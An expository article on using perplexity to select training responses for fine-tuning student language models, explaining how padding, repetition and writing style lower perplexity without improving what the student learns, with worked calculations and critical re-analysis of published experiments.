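# Perplexity as a measure of how useful training responses are, and how writing style distorts it

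## What perplexity is and how it is used to choose training responses

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A low value means that the model gave high probability to the words that came next. Researchers have long used perplexity to compare models by scoring several of them on the same text. Developers also score many candidate texts with a single model and use the scores to choose which texts to train that model on.

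*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

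A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting tokens across a vast body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it on a much smaller set of questions paired with good answers, called responses, to make each token of each response more probable. Very often another model, the teacher, wrote the responses, and the model that learns from them is the student (some papers say "target model"). In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) mention a typical pair, a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion.

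### Surprisal and perplexity

Before any fine-tuning, the developer feeds the student a question *x* followed by a finished response of *n* tokens, and reads off the probability that the student gives to each response token. The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability:

$$s_i = -\ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in nats. A token has a surprisal of 0 if the student gives it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. The student's probability for each token depends on the question and all earlier response tokens, even though the student did not generate them.

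Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)$$

Suppose the response is "The distance is 17", that it splits into four tokens, and that the student gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| distance | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 17 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

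The surprisals add up to 2.41, the average is 0.60, and the perplexity is e^0.60, or about 1.83. Roughly, the student was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.83 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1. More than half of the total surprisal comes from the one token that contains the answer.

The probability of the whole response is the product of the four token probabilities, 0.09. Each further token can only lower it, so ranking by total probability would nearly always put short responses first. Dividing by *n* to take the average removes this penalty on length.

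### One question, three correct answers

What is the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0)? The answer is 17, and Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, use this question to show how differently correct solutions can read. Here are three, in short form:

- **Direct:** The distance is √(8² + 15²) = √289 = 17.
- **Step by step:** Step 1: Find the horizontal difference, 8 − 0 = 8. Step 2: Find the vertical difference, 0 − 15 = −15. Step 3: Square both and add, 64 + 225 = 289. Step 4: Take the square root, √289 = 17.
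- **Redundant:** We want the distance between (0, 15) and (8, 0). To get the distance between these two points, we use the formula for the distance between two points. The formula gives √(8² + 15²), which is √289, which is 17. So the distance between the two points is 17.

A script that checks the final number passes all three, so correctness cannot settle which one the student should train on. Nor are the differences in length trivial. In the algebra data that Ren, Wu and Liu collected from GPT-4, direct answers averaged 329 tokens and step-by-step answers 452. ("Direct" does not mean a bare number. Their prompt asks for the reasoning, without any preamble.)

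A generation strategy is a teacher together with the prompt that determines how it writes. *Efficiently Selecting Response Generation Strategies for Synthetic Data Construction by Self-Aligned Perplexity* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) compares several strategies. In three of them, GPT-4o, its smaller version and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer directly. In three others, GPT-4o answers step by step, imitates two worked examples, or restates a human solution in its own words.

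### Which response, which teacher, which questions

The narrowest use of the score is to keep one response per question. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces a method called GRAPE, which gathers the available responses to each question, has the student score them, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes as usual. One of the paper's pools, drawn from the published training data of the open models Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, holds about 350,000 questions and 1.03 million responses, or roughly three per question. The paper describes the selection rule only as "highest probability". *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) implements it as the highest average log-probability per token, which ranks responses exactly as lowest perplexity does. *Compute as Teacher* (2025), which also picks a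 lowest-perplexity answer from several, leaves out the exponential in the perplexity formula because it never changes the order.

Before generating a full set of responses, a developer has to choose which teacher model to use and how to prompt it. The teacher's size is a poor guide. When Yang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on different teachers' solutions, it averaged 47.3% on four maths benchmarks with DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) as teacher and 52.0% with the much smaller Qwen-3-8B. Ren and colleagues (2025) propose testing each strategy, meaning a combination of teacher and prompt, on about 50 questions, averaging the student's scores over that sample, and generating the whole training set with the best-scoring strategy. They use a small sample because they observed that each strategy produces responses in much the same style from one question to the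 next.

Perplexity can also be used to explain, after the fact, why a teacher succeeded. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) compares three sources of training summaries. Across students of different sizes, median perplexity was 9.7 to 19.3 for summaries by Qwen3-14B, 13.6 to 28.8 for GPT-5-mini, and 34.1 to 76.5 for legal experts. Qwen3-14B was also the most effective teacher. But with only three sources, many other differences between them could produce the same ordering.

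Perplexity is also used to choose which questions to keep when only part of a dataset can be used for training. Each question typically comes with one response, and perplexity serves as a measure of difficulty. *InstructDiff* (2026) tests three such rules as baselines: keep the tenth of the examples with the lowest perplexity, the middle tenth, or the tenth with the highest. *PPL-Factory* (2026) argues for the middle band because these examples change the model more than easy ones do and are still learnable. Zhang and colleagues rightly distinguish this practice from their own, which chooses among responses to the same question. Perplexity can differ between questions because one subject is harder, but responses to the same question differ only in their wording and route to the answer, so results about choosing questions are weak evidence about choosing responses, and vice versa.

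### Why the score is cheap

A model can score a finished response in a single forward pass, one run of the whole text through the network that gives the probabilities of all the tokens at once, whereas it has to generate text one token at a time. Scoring requires no training or gradients. It also requires no verifier or test data, as Yang and colleagues point out for their own likelihood-based score, and there is no need to pay for grading by a person or a stronger model.

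The alternative is to fine-tune the student on each candidate set and see which works best. Ren and colleagues (2025) put each of their training runs at 5 to 48 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so trying six strategies on one dataset would take 30 to 288 hours. Scoring small samples from their datasets took about two hours.

This saving is limited because perplexity scores do not measure correctness and apply to only one student model. Zhang and colleagues therefore used final answers to filter their generated responses before ranking them. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) notes that a developer with several students must run the entire pool through each of them. It proposes reusing the probabilities that the teacher computed while writing the responses, in the hope that these give a similar ranking to the student's own probabilities.

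### What counts as useful

A training response is useful if training on it makes the student more accurate on questions the student has not trained on. These questions usually come from the same task. For example, researchers might fine-tune the student on a thousand maths problems and count how many new ones it solves at the first attempt.

A second aim is for the student to keep its other abilities, which fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage. This damage is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can be severe even when the student does well on the target task. Ren and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 reading-comprehension questions, once with bare correct answers and once with answers that GPT-4o had explained. The two versions scored almost the same on new reading questions, 74.0% and 74.8% respectively. On grade-school maths, the model scored 39.3% before fine-tuning,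 8.2% after training on bare answers and 51.2% after training on explained answers. Presumably the model trained on bare answers had learned to stop showing its working.

### Two opposed intuitions

The case for choosing low-perplexity responses starts from the hypothesis that a model learns better from responses that resemble what it would write itself. Ren and colleagues proposed this in 2024 after noticing that student models often did better with model-written solutions than with human ones, and that the model-written solutions had lower perplexity. Later literature calls it the familiarity hypothesis.

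Zhang and colleagues give a reason why this might hold. Pretraining gives the student broad and fairly robust knowledge, and a fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the pretraining data. If the responses are very different from what the student would write, a few thousand examples have to change it a great deal, and it may forget things or learn accidental patterns. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) makes a related point about models that operate websites. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is largest on the tokens most foreign to the student, so much of the training can go into copying the teacher's style. Taken to its conclusion, this argument implies that the student should train only on its own output. Zhang and colleagues don't go that far, because such a model may reinforce its biases and learn nothing new.

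Familiarity and perplexity are not quite the same thing, however. Ren and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the familiarity of a response ŷ is its average similarity to the answers *y* that the student *M* would give:

$$F(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M}\left[s(y, \hat{y})\right]$$

Here *s* measures similarity in meaning. If *s* counts only word-for-word matches, *F* reduces to the probability of ŷ, from which perplexity is calculated. But a student might readily produce the same reasoning in other words, so ŷ can have high perplexity even when its reasoning is familiar to the student.

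The opposing intuition is that the student learns little from text it already predicts well. Dang and colleagues trace this view to a long line of work on active learning, which treats the examples that are hard for the model as the most valuable. The arithmetic of training supports this view. Fine-tuning changes the raw score behind each token's probability, and the gradient of the surprisal with respect to that score is *p* − 1, where *p* is the token's current probability. In the four-token example, the gradient has size 0.10 for "is" (probability 0.90) and 0.75 for "17" (probability 0.25). For a token with probability 1, it is zero.

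The conflict is sharper than it may look, because training directly reduces the perplexity used to score responses. *LARK* (2026) defines the fine-tuning loss for a response as the average surprisal of its tokens, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Choosing the response with the lowest perplexity therefore means choosing the one on which the student has the least to correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that a good response must be both familiar and informative, and Dang and colleagues find that whether lower or higher perplexity is better depends on the size of the student and the length of training.

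Perplexity does not show why a token is surprising. The token may belong to a step of reasoning that the student would not have found, or it may just be the teacher's turn of phrase, and both can contribute the same number of nats to the average. Similarly, a response can be predictable because it suits the student or because it keeps restating the question. Ren and colleagues reported in 2025 that wordy and step-by-step answers can score low without training the student any better.

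## Why padding and repetition lower perplexity in theory

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so adding tokens with below-average surprisal lowers it. Suppose a student scores a correct answer of 100 tokens, each with a surprisal of 1.0 nat. A second version adds 100 tokens of filler, meaning highly predictable words that contribute no reasoning, each with a surprisal of 0.1 nats. For simplicity, assume the filler doesn't change the surprisal of the original tokens.

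| | Original | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 200 |
| Total surprisal (nats) | 100 | 110 |
| Average surprisal (nats) | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 1.73 |

The filler adds 10 nats to the total, so the student assigns the whole padded text a probability about 22,000 times lower (e^10 ≈ 22,000), even though perplexity makes the padded version look much more familiar to the student.

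In general, if a share *q* of the tokens is filler with average surprisal *f*, and the other tokens average *s*, then

$$\ln \text{PPL} = (1-q)\,s + q\,f$$

Padding lowers perplexity whenever *f* is smaller than *s*. With enough filler, the perplexity approaches e^*f* (1.11 in the example), no matter how hard the reasoning is for the student. Padding can also reverse a ranking. A different, unpadded answer whose tokens average 0.6 nats has a perplexity of 1.82, which is well below the original answer's perplexity but above the padded version's.

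### Per-token average and whole-text probability

The probability of a response of *n* tokens and its perplexity are related by

$$\ln P(y \mid x) = -\,n \ln \text{PPL}$$

For two responses of equal length, both quantities give the same ranking. For responses of different lengths they can disagree, as they do in the table, and papers on data selection sometimes overlook this. *The Signal Is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) defines the "global average log probability" of a response, which is the negative logarithm of its perplexity, and describes it as proportional to the log-probability of the whole response. That is true only among responses of equal length, because the factor between the two, 1/*n*, changes with length.

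The difference matters for GRAPE, in which Zhang and colleagues keep the most probable response. Taken literally, that rule would select the original answer, which is 22,000 times as probable as the padded one. The per-token version, which later papers use, selects the padded one. A developer who reads that "the most probable response" worked best therefore needs to know which rule the experimenters used, because total probability favours short answers and per-token probability can favour long ones.

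Switching to whole-text probability would not solve the problem, because its penalty on length also falls on steps that the student needs to see.

### Low perplexity for a text the student would almost never write

A 22,000-fold drop in probability can be normal. Any 100-token continuation lowers the probability of the whole text, because there are many ways to write one. If the student habitually added chatter after its answers, in any of 22,000 equally likely wordings, each wording would lower the log-probability by 10 nats, and all of them would be normal for that student.

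Suppose instead that the student would have stopped after the answer, giving a probability of 0.99 to the marker that ends a response. The first filler token can then have a probability of at most 0.01, which means a loss of at least 4.6 nats. If the other 99 filler tokens have a loss of about 0.055 nats each, the filler still totals 10 nats. The student would write this padding at most once in a hundred attempts, yet the perplexity is the same 1.73, because averaging hides the first token's high loss among 99 predictable tokens.

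Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) give a more general account in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. At each step, the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is the expected surprisal of a token sampled from them. They prove that when a model generates a long text by sampling this way, the text's average surprisal is almost certainly close to its average entropy. Texts that meet this condition form the model's "typical set". A text whose average surprisal is clearly lower than its average entropy is "over-typical", and the model almost never produces one by sampling.

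Their simplest example is a model with two tokens that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9. Its entropy is 0.33 nats per step. The string that never changes token averages 0.11 nats per step, and no other string of the same length is as probable. But the model would write 100 identical tokens in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly everything it writes switches token about one step in ten, because there are far more strings of that kind. The text with the lowest perplexity is therefore the most probable single text, but it is very untypical of what the model writes.

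The same thing happens with real text. Mudireddy and colleagues scored an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* with Llama 3.1 8B and found an average entropy of just 0.08 nats. They conclude that the model has memorised the passage and gives each token a probability of around 99%. The model would still be expected to depart from the book after about 100 tokens if it generated text freely.

If familiarity means closeness to what the student would write, the natural target is therefore an average surprisal near the student's own entropy, and a lower value is no improvement. Most text from other sources starts above that target. For example, a magazine article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro both had an average surprisal well above the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B. For such text, a lower perplexity may well mean a closer match, but not necessarily when filler brings the average down.

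### Repetition makes later tokens cheaper

So far we have assumed that the probability of each filler token is fixed. In real models, repeated content becomes more predictable as it accumulates, because a model assigns higher probability to words already in the text. Just and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Models learn self-conditioning, whereas dilution is arithmetic and holds for any model.

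Researchers first studied repetition as a fault in text generation. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) to search for the most probable continuation of a passage, and the output often repeated in a loop. They then found that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases, short or long, even when they picked the phrase at random instead of taking it from human text. They also found that GPT-2 could generate text with a lower perplexity than human writing, but that such text tended to be repetitive and lack variety.

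Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time. Further repetitions raised the probabilities until they levelled off, and the probabilities rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model uses a shortcut. Given "I love oranges. I love", it can match "I love" to its earlier occurrence and copy the word that followed.

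Models learn this from human writing, even though people almost never repeat a whole sentence immediately (0.02% of cases in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used). But *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a single word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model trained to predict such text learns this pattern, and the paper suggests that the model extends it to longer phrases.

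Later work has found the same effect in other settings. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that token probabilities rose and entropy fell to low values over the first ten cycles of repeated text. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into the context of two speech models. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models produced it over the next 20 seconds.

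A small calculation shows what this does to perplexity. Take a sentence of 20 tokens that costs 20 nats the first time, and suppose that each further copy costs half as much as the one before:

| Copies | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.00 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 40 | 30.00 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 60 | 35.00 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 100 | 38.75 | 1.47 |

The halving is invented, and the probabilities in Xu and colleagues' experiment levelled off, so real copies would not keep getting easier to predict forever. But repetition does make filler easier to predict, so *f* falls as a response includes more filler of the same kind. This lowers perplexity further than dilution alone would.

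Repeated phrases can lower perplexity even when no whole sentence is repeated. The redundant solution to the distance problem contains the words "distance between" four times. The step-by-step solution follows "Find the horizontal difference" with "Find the vertical difference", and by then the label "Step 2:" and most of the phrase are easy to predict. Intermediate results also become easier to predict when they are repeated. The student may give 289 a fairly low probability when it first appears as the sum, and a probability close to 1 when it reappears under the square root.

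Just and colleagues measured such jumps in long reasoning traces. They distinguish confidence that a step is justified from confidence that a token matches earlier text, and perplexity combines the two. Deleting every repeat would be a poor remedy because a solution has to reuse its own results. It would remove repeats the argument needs, such as the second 289, along with unnecessary ones such as the fourth "distance between".

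### The fluency trap

Just and colleagues also prove that a fluent wrong answer can beat a correct one, a result they call the "fluency trap". They compare a correct and a "hallucinated" response to the same question, both *m* tokens long. At *N* of the positions the tokens carry the logic, and at the rest they are a matter of style. The theorem makes two assumptions about the log-probabilities that the student gives:

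- At every style position, the hallucinated response's token scores at least δ nats higher than the correct response's.
- At every logic position, it scores at most Δ nats lower.

Both δ and Δ are positive. The hallucinated response then has the higher average log-probability, and so the lower perplexity, whenever

$$m > \frac{N(\Delta + \delta)}{\delta}$$

The proof adds up the advantages and penalties across all token positions. The *m* − *N* style positions give the hallucinated response an advantage of at least (*m* − *N*)δ nats, and the *N* logic positions reduce that advantage by at most *N*Δ. If (*m* − *N*)δ is larger than *N*Δ, the hallucinated response has lower perplexity. With 20 logic tokens, a penalty of up to 3 nats on each, and an advantage of at least 0.1 nats per style token, this holds for any response longer than 620 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the hallucinated response's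 net advantage is at least 0.038 nats per token.

Real responses meet these assumptions only loosely. Two solutions rarely have the same length or keep their logic in the same positions, and a fluent response will not be more predictable at every style token. This last requirement is stricter than necessary, since the proof also works if the style tokens' negative log-probability is δ nats lower on average. The theorem's result is also weaker when *N* grows with *m*, as it does when a longer solution contains more reasoning. The result then depends on the share of logic tokens, which has to stay below about 3.2% in the example.

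A more basic limit is that the theorem does not cover padding. It compares two responses of the same length, so whole-text probability would make the same mistake as perplexity. The fluency trap and the dilution example are therefore separate faults. The fluency trap comes from giving a stylistic token the same weight as a decisive one, while dilution comes from dividing by a length that filler has increased. The typical pool also doesn't contain the theorem's hallucinated response, because developers usually remove wrong answers before ranking. But the algebra doesn't depend on the response being wrong, so it applies equally to a correct response that is smoother and teaches less.

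Just and colleagues then give a theorem that favours their own score, local average log-probability (LALP). LALP scores each reasoning step given only the question and a few preceding steps, then averages the scores. Suppose two responses each have *p* steps and score equally on all but one, a "fatal" step on which the correct response is better by at least γ nats per token. The correct response's LALP is then higher by at least γ/*p*. Since a trace of over 10,000 tokens has perhaps 100 to 300 steps, Just and colleagues argue that LALP dilutes the difference on the fatal step far less than perplexity does.

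That comparison is too generous, because γ is already an average over the tokens of the fatal step, so the difference is partly diluted before the division by *p*. If all steps are equally long, averaging over steps gives the same result as averaging over tokens. For example, a difference of 1 nat per token in one 50-token step, in a trace of 200 such steps, averages 0.005 nats either way. Weighting steps equally helps only if the fatal step is shorter than most, which is plausible when the rest is wordy. The two theorems also start from different assumptions, since style can favour the wrong response in the first but not in the second. A corollary relaxes the second theorem's assumption by allowing the correct response to score up to η nats worse on each of the other steps, but the guarantee then requires γ to exceed (*p* − 1)η. With 200 steps and a γ of 1 nat, η has to stay below 0.005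 nats, so a very slight difference in style across the trace is enough to void the guarantee.

LALP's other likely advantage is that it cuts off most of the earlier text, and with it the chance to copy, but these theorems do not cover that. In the same appendix, Just and colleagues model a learner that has seen only neighbouring steps, and prove that it guesses uniformly about distant ones. They acknowledge that a real model may repeat itself by default, which is the opposite of guessing uniformly, and that their theory leaves this out.

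### A wrong copy with almost the same perplexity

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues study a task in which a model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and has to reproduce the string. They prove, without any assumption about style, that if a model can confidently copy one endless string at any length, then for every sufficiently long piece of it there is another string that the model copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity.

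The proof applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, under these conditions:

- The position embeddings are compact, meaning that the numbers that encode a token's position stay within a bounded range however long the text is. Veličković and colleagues consider this true of most schemes in current use.
- The model decodes greedily, always choosing the most probable token.
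- There is an infinite string of which the model copies every initial piece correctly, giving each correct bit a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.
- The software never lets a token's probability fall all the way to zero, so no surprisal is infinite.

The explanation relies mainly on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). If two inputs have the same length, end in the same token, and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model's next-token probabilities for them are almost the same. How small the share must be depends on the model but not on the length of the input.

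Flipping one bit in a long string that the model copies correctly changes only 1/*N* of the string, where *N* is its length in bits. When *N* is large, this barely changes the model's predictions, so it still writes the original string, which is now the wrong answer. The correct value of the flipped bit may have a very high surprisal, but perplexity depends on the average surprisal over all *N* bits. If the model gives the correct value a probability of one in a million, its surprisal is 13.8 nats. Over 10,000 bits, this raises the average by 0.0014 nats and the perplexity by about 0.14%.

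When Veličković and colleagues calculate perplexity, they feed the model its own output, whereas developers scoring training responses feed it the finished reference text. This makes little difference to the argument. With the reference text, the model also reads the flipped bit, and the continuity theorem fails at one more position, right after that bit, because the last tokens no longer match. Two large but finite surprisals divided by *N* still approach zero as *N* grows.

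The result depends on more conditions when the model samples randomly. If the model can be wrong with probability γ at each bit of the original string, and the flipped bit shifts its predictions by at most ε, the chance that it writes anything other than the original string is at most *N*(γ + ε). The model is sure to be misled only while that product is small. When the strings are longer, it may make random errors on both.

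The researchers tested the prediction on a small transformer trained only to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. One string was all zeros and the other ended in a one. As the strings got longer, the models' predictions for the two converged, the probability of copying the second string correctly fell sharply, and the two perplexities moved closer. The Gemma results were noisy because the model counts badly and sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early, so the trend is clearer than the individual points.

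Pasten and colleagues found models most sensitive to changes near the end of a sequence, so a flipped final bit should be among the easier changes to detect. But a row of identical zeros is an extreme case of repetition, and models may respond differently to other strings. The architecture matters too, since Pasten and colleagues made models markedly more sensitive by scaling attention with the logarithm of the text's length.

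The closest parallel among training responses is a long solution with one wrong step in the middle and the right answer at the end. A script that checks the final answer would accept it, and its perplexity could be almost the same as that of a sound solution. The theorem does not give the length at which this must happen for any particular model, and that length could exceed the model's context window.

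### From the score to the training signal

Veličković and colleagues also conclude that if the model's loss on the original string goes to zero as the string grows, the gradient of its loss on the flipped string does too, so training hardly corrects the error. In their proof, they state that the predictions approach the correct values at every position, which is false at the flipped bit, where the model remains confidently wrong. The conclusion still holds if the trainer averages the token losses, because the error at that bit is bounded and averaging divides it by *N*. If the trainer adds up the losses instead, the gradient from the flipped bit keeps its full size.

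Padding weakens the training signal in the same way. A token at 1.0 nat has a probability of 0.37, so the gradient with respect to its raw score has size 0.63. For a filler token at 0.1 nats, the size is about 0.10. Ignoring the gradients' directions, the average size per token is 0.63 for the original answer and 0.36 for the padded one. The padded answer therefore has lower perplexity but a weaker effect on the student, at least when each response counts equally in the loss.

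The theorems don't include the student's accuracy after training, so only experiments can show how often padding and repetition lead a developer to choose worse training data. If every candidate contains the same share of equally predictable filler, then by the first formula in this section, the filler lowers all the averages without changing their order. Selection goes wrong only when candidates differ more in their filler than in how well their reasoning suits the student. That may be rare among several answers from one teacher and common among answers from teachers with different habits. Some apparent padding may also be useful. A student that learns to restate the question or check its result might solve more problems, even though those tokens were easy to predict.

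## What happens to the score when only the style changes

The theory predicts that a wordier or more repetitive answer can score better even if its reasoning is no better. Researchers can check this by collecting the same answer in several styles and scoring them all with one student model. This can show that the score changes with style, but because it involves no training, it can't show whether the student learns more from the version with the better score.

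### Answers written to be as repetitive as possible

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) ran such a check with Mistral-7B as the student in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their paper on choosing generation strategies. They used commonsense questions from ECQA, which has five options per question, and PIQA, which has two and covers everyday physical tasks. They gave a teacher each question with its correct answer, and told it to pretend not to know the answer and to be "as repetitive and step by step and redundant as possible".

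For comparison, they scored GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step and direct answers. Mistral-7B's perplexities were:

| Style of answer | ECQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 4.48 | 4.29 |
| Redundant | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Direct | 5.55 | 6.28 |

The direct answers scored worst on both tasks. Their average surprisal was higher than that of the step-by-step answers by 0.22 nats per token on ECQA and 0.38 on PIQA. By the dilution arithmetic, a direct PIQA answer would match the step-by-step average if filler at 0.1 nats per token made up only 22% of its tokens.

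The redundant answers, however, had higher perplexity than the step-by-step ones on both tasks. The redundancy prompt asked for steps as well as repetition, so the step-by-step answers are the closest available control, and compared with them, the repetition seems to have made the score slightly worse. The step-by-step layout could therefore account for the redundant answers' whole advantage over direct answers. Perhaps the teacher reworded each repetition, making it harder to predict than the exact copies in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The table doesn't give the answer lengths or the number of questions, so it is hard to say more.

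The sets also differed in more than style. The teacher wrote each one afresh, and two explanations of the same correct option may give different reasons for it. The test shows that the way a teacher writes can change the score a lot while the final answer stays the same, but it doesn't isolate repetition as the cause.

### Whether the student would write this way

Ren and colleagues argue against perplexity partly on the grounds that the student seldom writes in the styles that get better scores. In the earlier version of their paper, they report looking at the student's own first answers and finding that step-by-step or redundant ones were very unlikely on some tasks. In the published version, they say more generally that the model "rarely generates such responses" when it answers freely.

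Neither version supports this with a count of how many of Mistral's ECQA answers were written in steps. Checking 50 answers would have taken little extra work, because the replacement score, self-aligned perplexity, already requires the student to answer a sample of questions. The same table lists scores recomputed with a sample answer in the prompt, but those samples were written in the three styles being tested, so the scores don't show which style Mistral uses without an example.

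The claim is easy to believe for the redundant answers, since few models say everything several times unless asked to. It is less obvious for the step-by-step answers, where whether it holds probably depends on the task. On grade-school maths, step-by-step answers come closer to Mistral's style than Claude's direct answers do, as measured by Ren and colleagues' own replacement score.

### Accuracy after training on the same answers

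Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the step-by-step and direct answers, so we can compare the scores with the training results. Each training set had up to 1,000 answers. They trained the model for 20 passes through the set using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and then tested it on up to 1,000 questions. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

Mistral, the student, reached nearly the same accuracy with both styles. On ECQA, it scored 70.6% after training on step-by-step answers and 70.3% after training on direct ones. On PIQA, the figures were 86.2% and 86.4%. Before training, it scored 57.6% on ECQA and 69.2% on PIQA, so it improved substantially with either style.

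These printed averages are slightly wrong. They match the individual runs only if the second run is counted twice and the third is left out. With all three runs, the averages are 70.7% and 70.4% on ECQA, and 85.5% and 86.7% on PIQA. On PIQA, the direct answers, which had much higher perplexity, therefore score about one point higher. But one point is roughly the sampling error of a single accuracy on 1,000 questions, so "level" is still a fair description.

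Ren and colleagues call this a failure of perplexity and describe the direct answers as high-quality. The accuracies support a milder conclusion, that perplexity differed sharply between two training sets that were about equally useful. A developer who chose by perplexity would have lost at most one point of accuracy. PIQA is also a weak test, because all six strategies tested there that used a teacher's written reasoning finished within two points of one another. A bad choice could lose more accuracy on ECQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct answers brought Mistral to 73.5% there, about three points above either of GPT-4o's styles, but the paper doesn't list their perplexity.

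Neither version of Ren and colleagues' paper includes a model trained on the redundant answers, so there is no accuracy figure for them. The paper claims that low perplexity need not mean better training for both step-by-step and redundant answers, but Ren and colleagues did not test this for the redundant ones. Those answers might have taught Mistral less than the direct ones, or just as much.

### Three pairs that perplexity ranked the wrong way

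Ren and colleagues also list three cases in which the answers with lower perplexity produced the less accurate student. Each case compares GPT-4o's step-by-step answers with Claude's direct ones. The tasks are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), the algebra part of MATH (competition problems), and API-Bank, where the model must write the correct request to a software tool. The last column of the table adds the accuracy after training on GPT-4o's direct answers, for which the paper gives no perplexity on these tasks. All accuracies are averages of the three runs.

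| Student and task | GPT-4o, step by step: perplexity | Accuracy | Claude, direct: perplexity | Accuracy | GPT-4o, direct: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 2.09 | 62.7% | 1.96 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3, MATH algebra | 1.88 | 55.9% | 1.84 | 49.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, API-Bank | 3.02 | 41.2% | 3.14 | 46.1% | 43.4% |

On API-Bank, the step-by-step answers had lower perplexity but trained the worse student, which fits the theory that perplexity can mislead by favouring answers written in steps. Perplexity was also misleading on GSM8K and MATH, but that bias can't be the reason, because the step-by-step answers there had higher perplexity and trained the better student.

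The gaps in perplexity are small, between 0.02 and 0.06 nats per token, even though choosing the wrong style lost between three and six points. The gaps were much larger, 0.22 and 0.38, on the commonsense questions, where the choice hardly mattered. A developer who saw 1.84 against 1.88 would be wise not to conclude much from the difference.

These pairs are weaker evidence about style than they appear, because the teacher changes along with the layout. With GPT-4o as the teacher for both, the difference between step-by-step and direct answers shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.7 on GSM8K, and from 6.4 to 0.2 on MATH. So most of the accuracy difference that perplexity mispredicted on the maths tasks came from the change of teacher between Claude and GPT-4o. On API-Bank, a difference of about two points remains, but the accuracies there are all multiples of 1/245, which suggests a test set of 245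 questions and a sampling error of around three points.

Ren and colleagues also chose these pairs as examples of their own score doing better than perplexity, so the pairs show that such reversals happen but not how often.

Style can affect how useful a response is for training. On API-Bank, Llama 3 averaged 46.9% after training on GPT-4o's direct answers and 23.1% after training on its step-by-step answers. Mistral's average fell from 50.3% to 36.8%, although its three step-by-step runs ranged from 29.8% to 47.8%. GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers, and only the prompt differed. A score that ignored style would miss these differences, so the problem with perplexity is that it responds to style whether or not the style helps. The paper lists no perplexities for these two students on API-Bank, so we can't tell whether perplexity would have predicted the worse results from step-by-step answers.

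### Numbers and phrases that become cheap when repeated

Ren and colleagues' tests compare whole answers. Just and colleagues looked for self-conditioning inside long reasoning traces. In one trace the final answer, 177, appears three times. The probability of its last digit was:

| Mention | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First calculation | 16.0% | 1.83 |
| Verification | 90.4% | 0.10 |
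| Final answer | 99.99% | 0.00003 |

This digit has a perplexity of 1.9 averaged over its three mentions, but it would have had a perplexity of 6.2 if the trace had contained only the first. The later mentions lowered the average without making the calculation any easier for the model.

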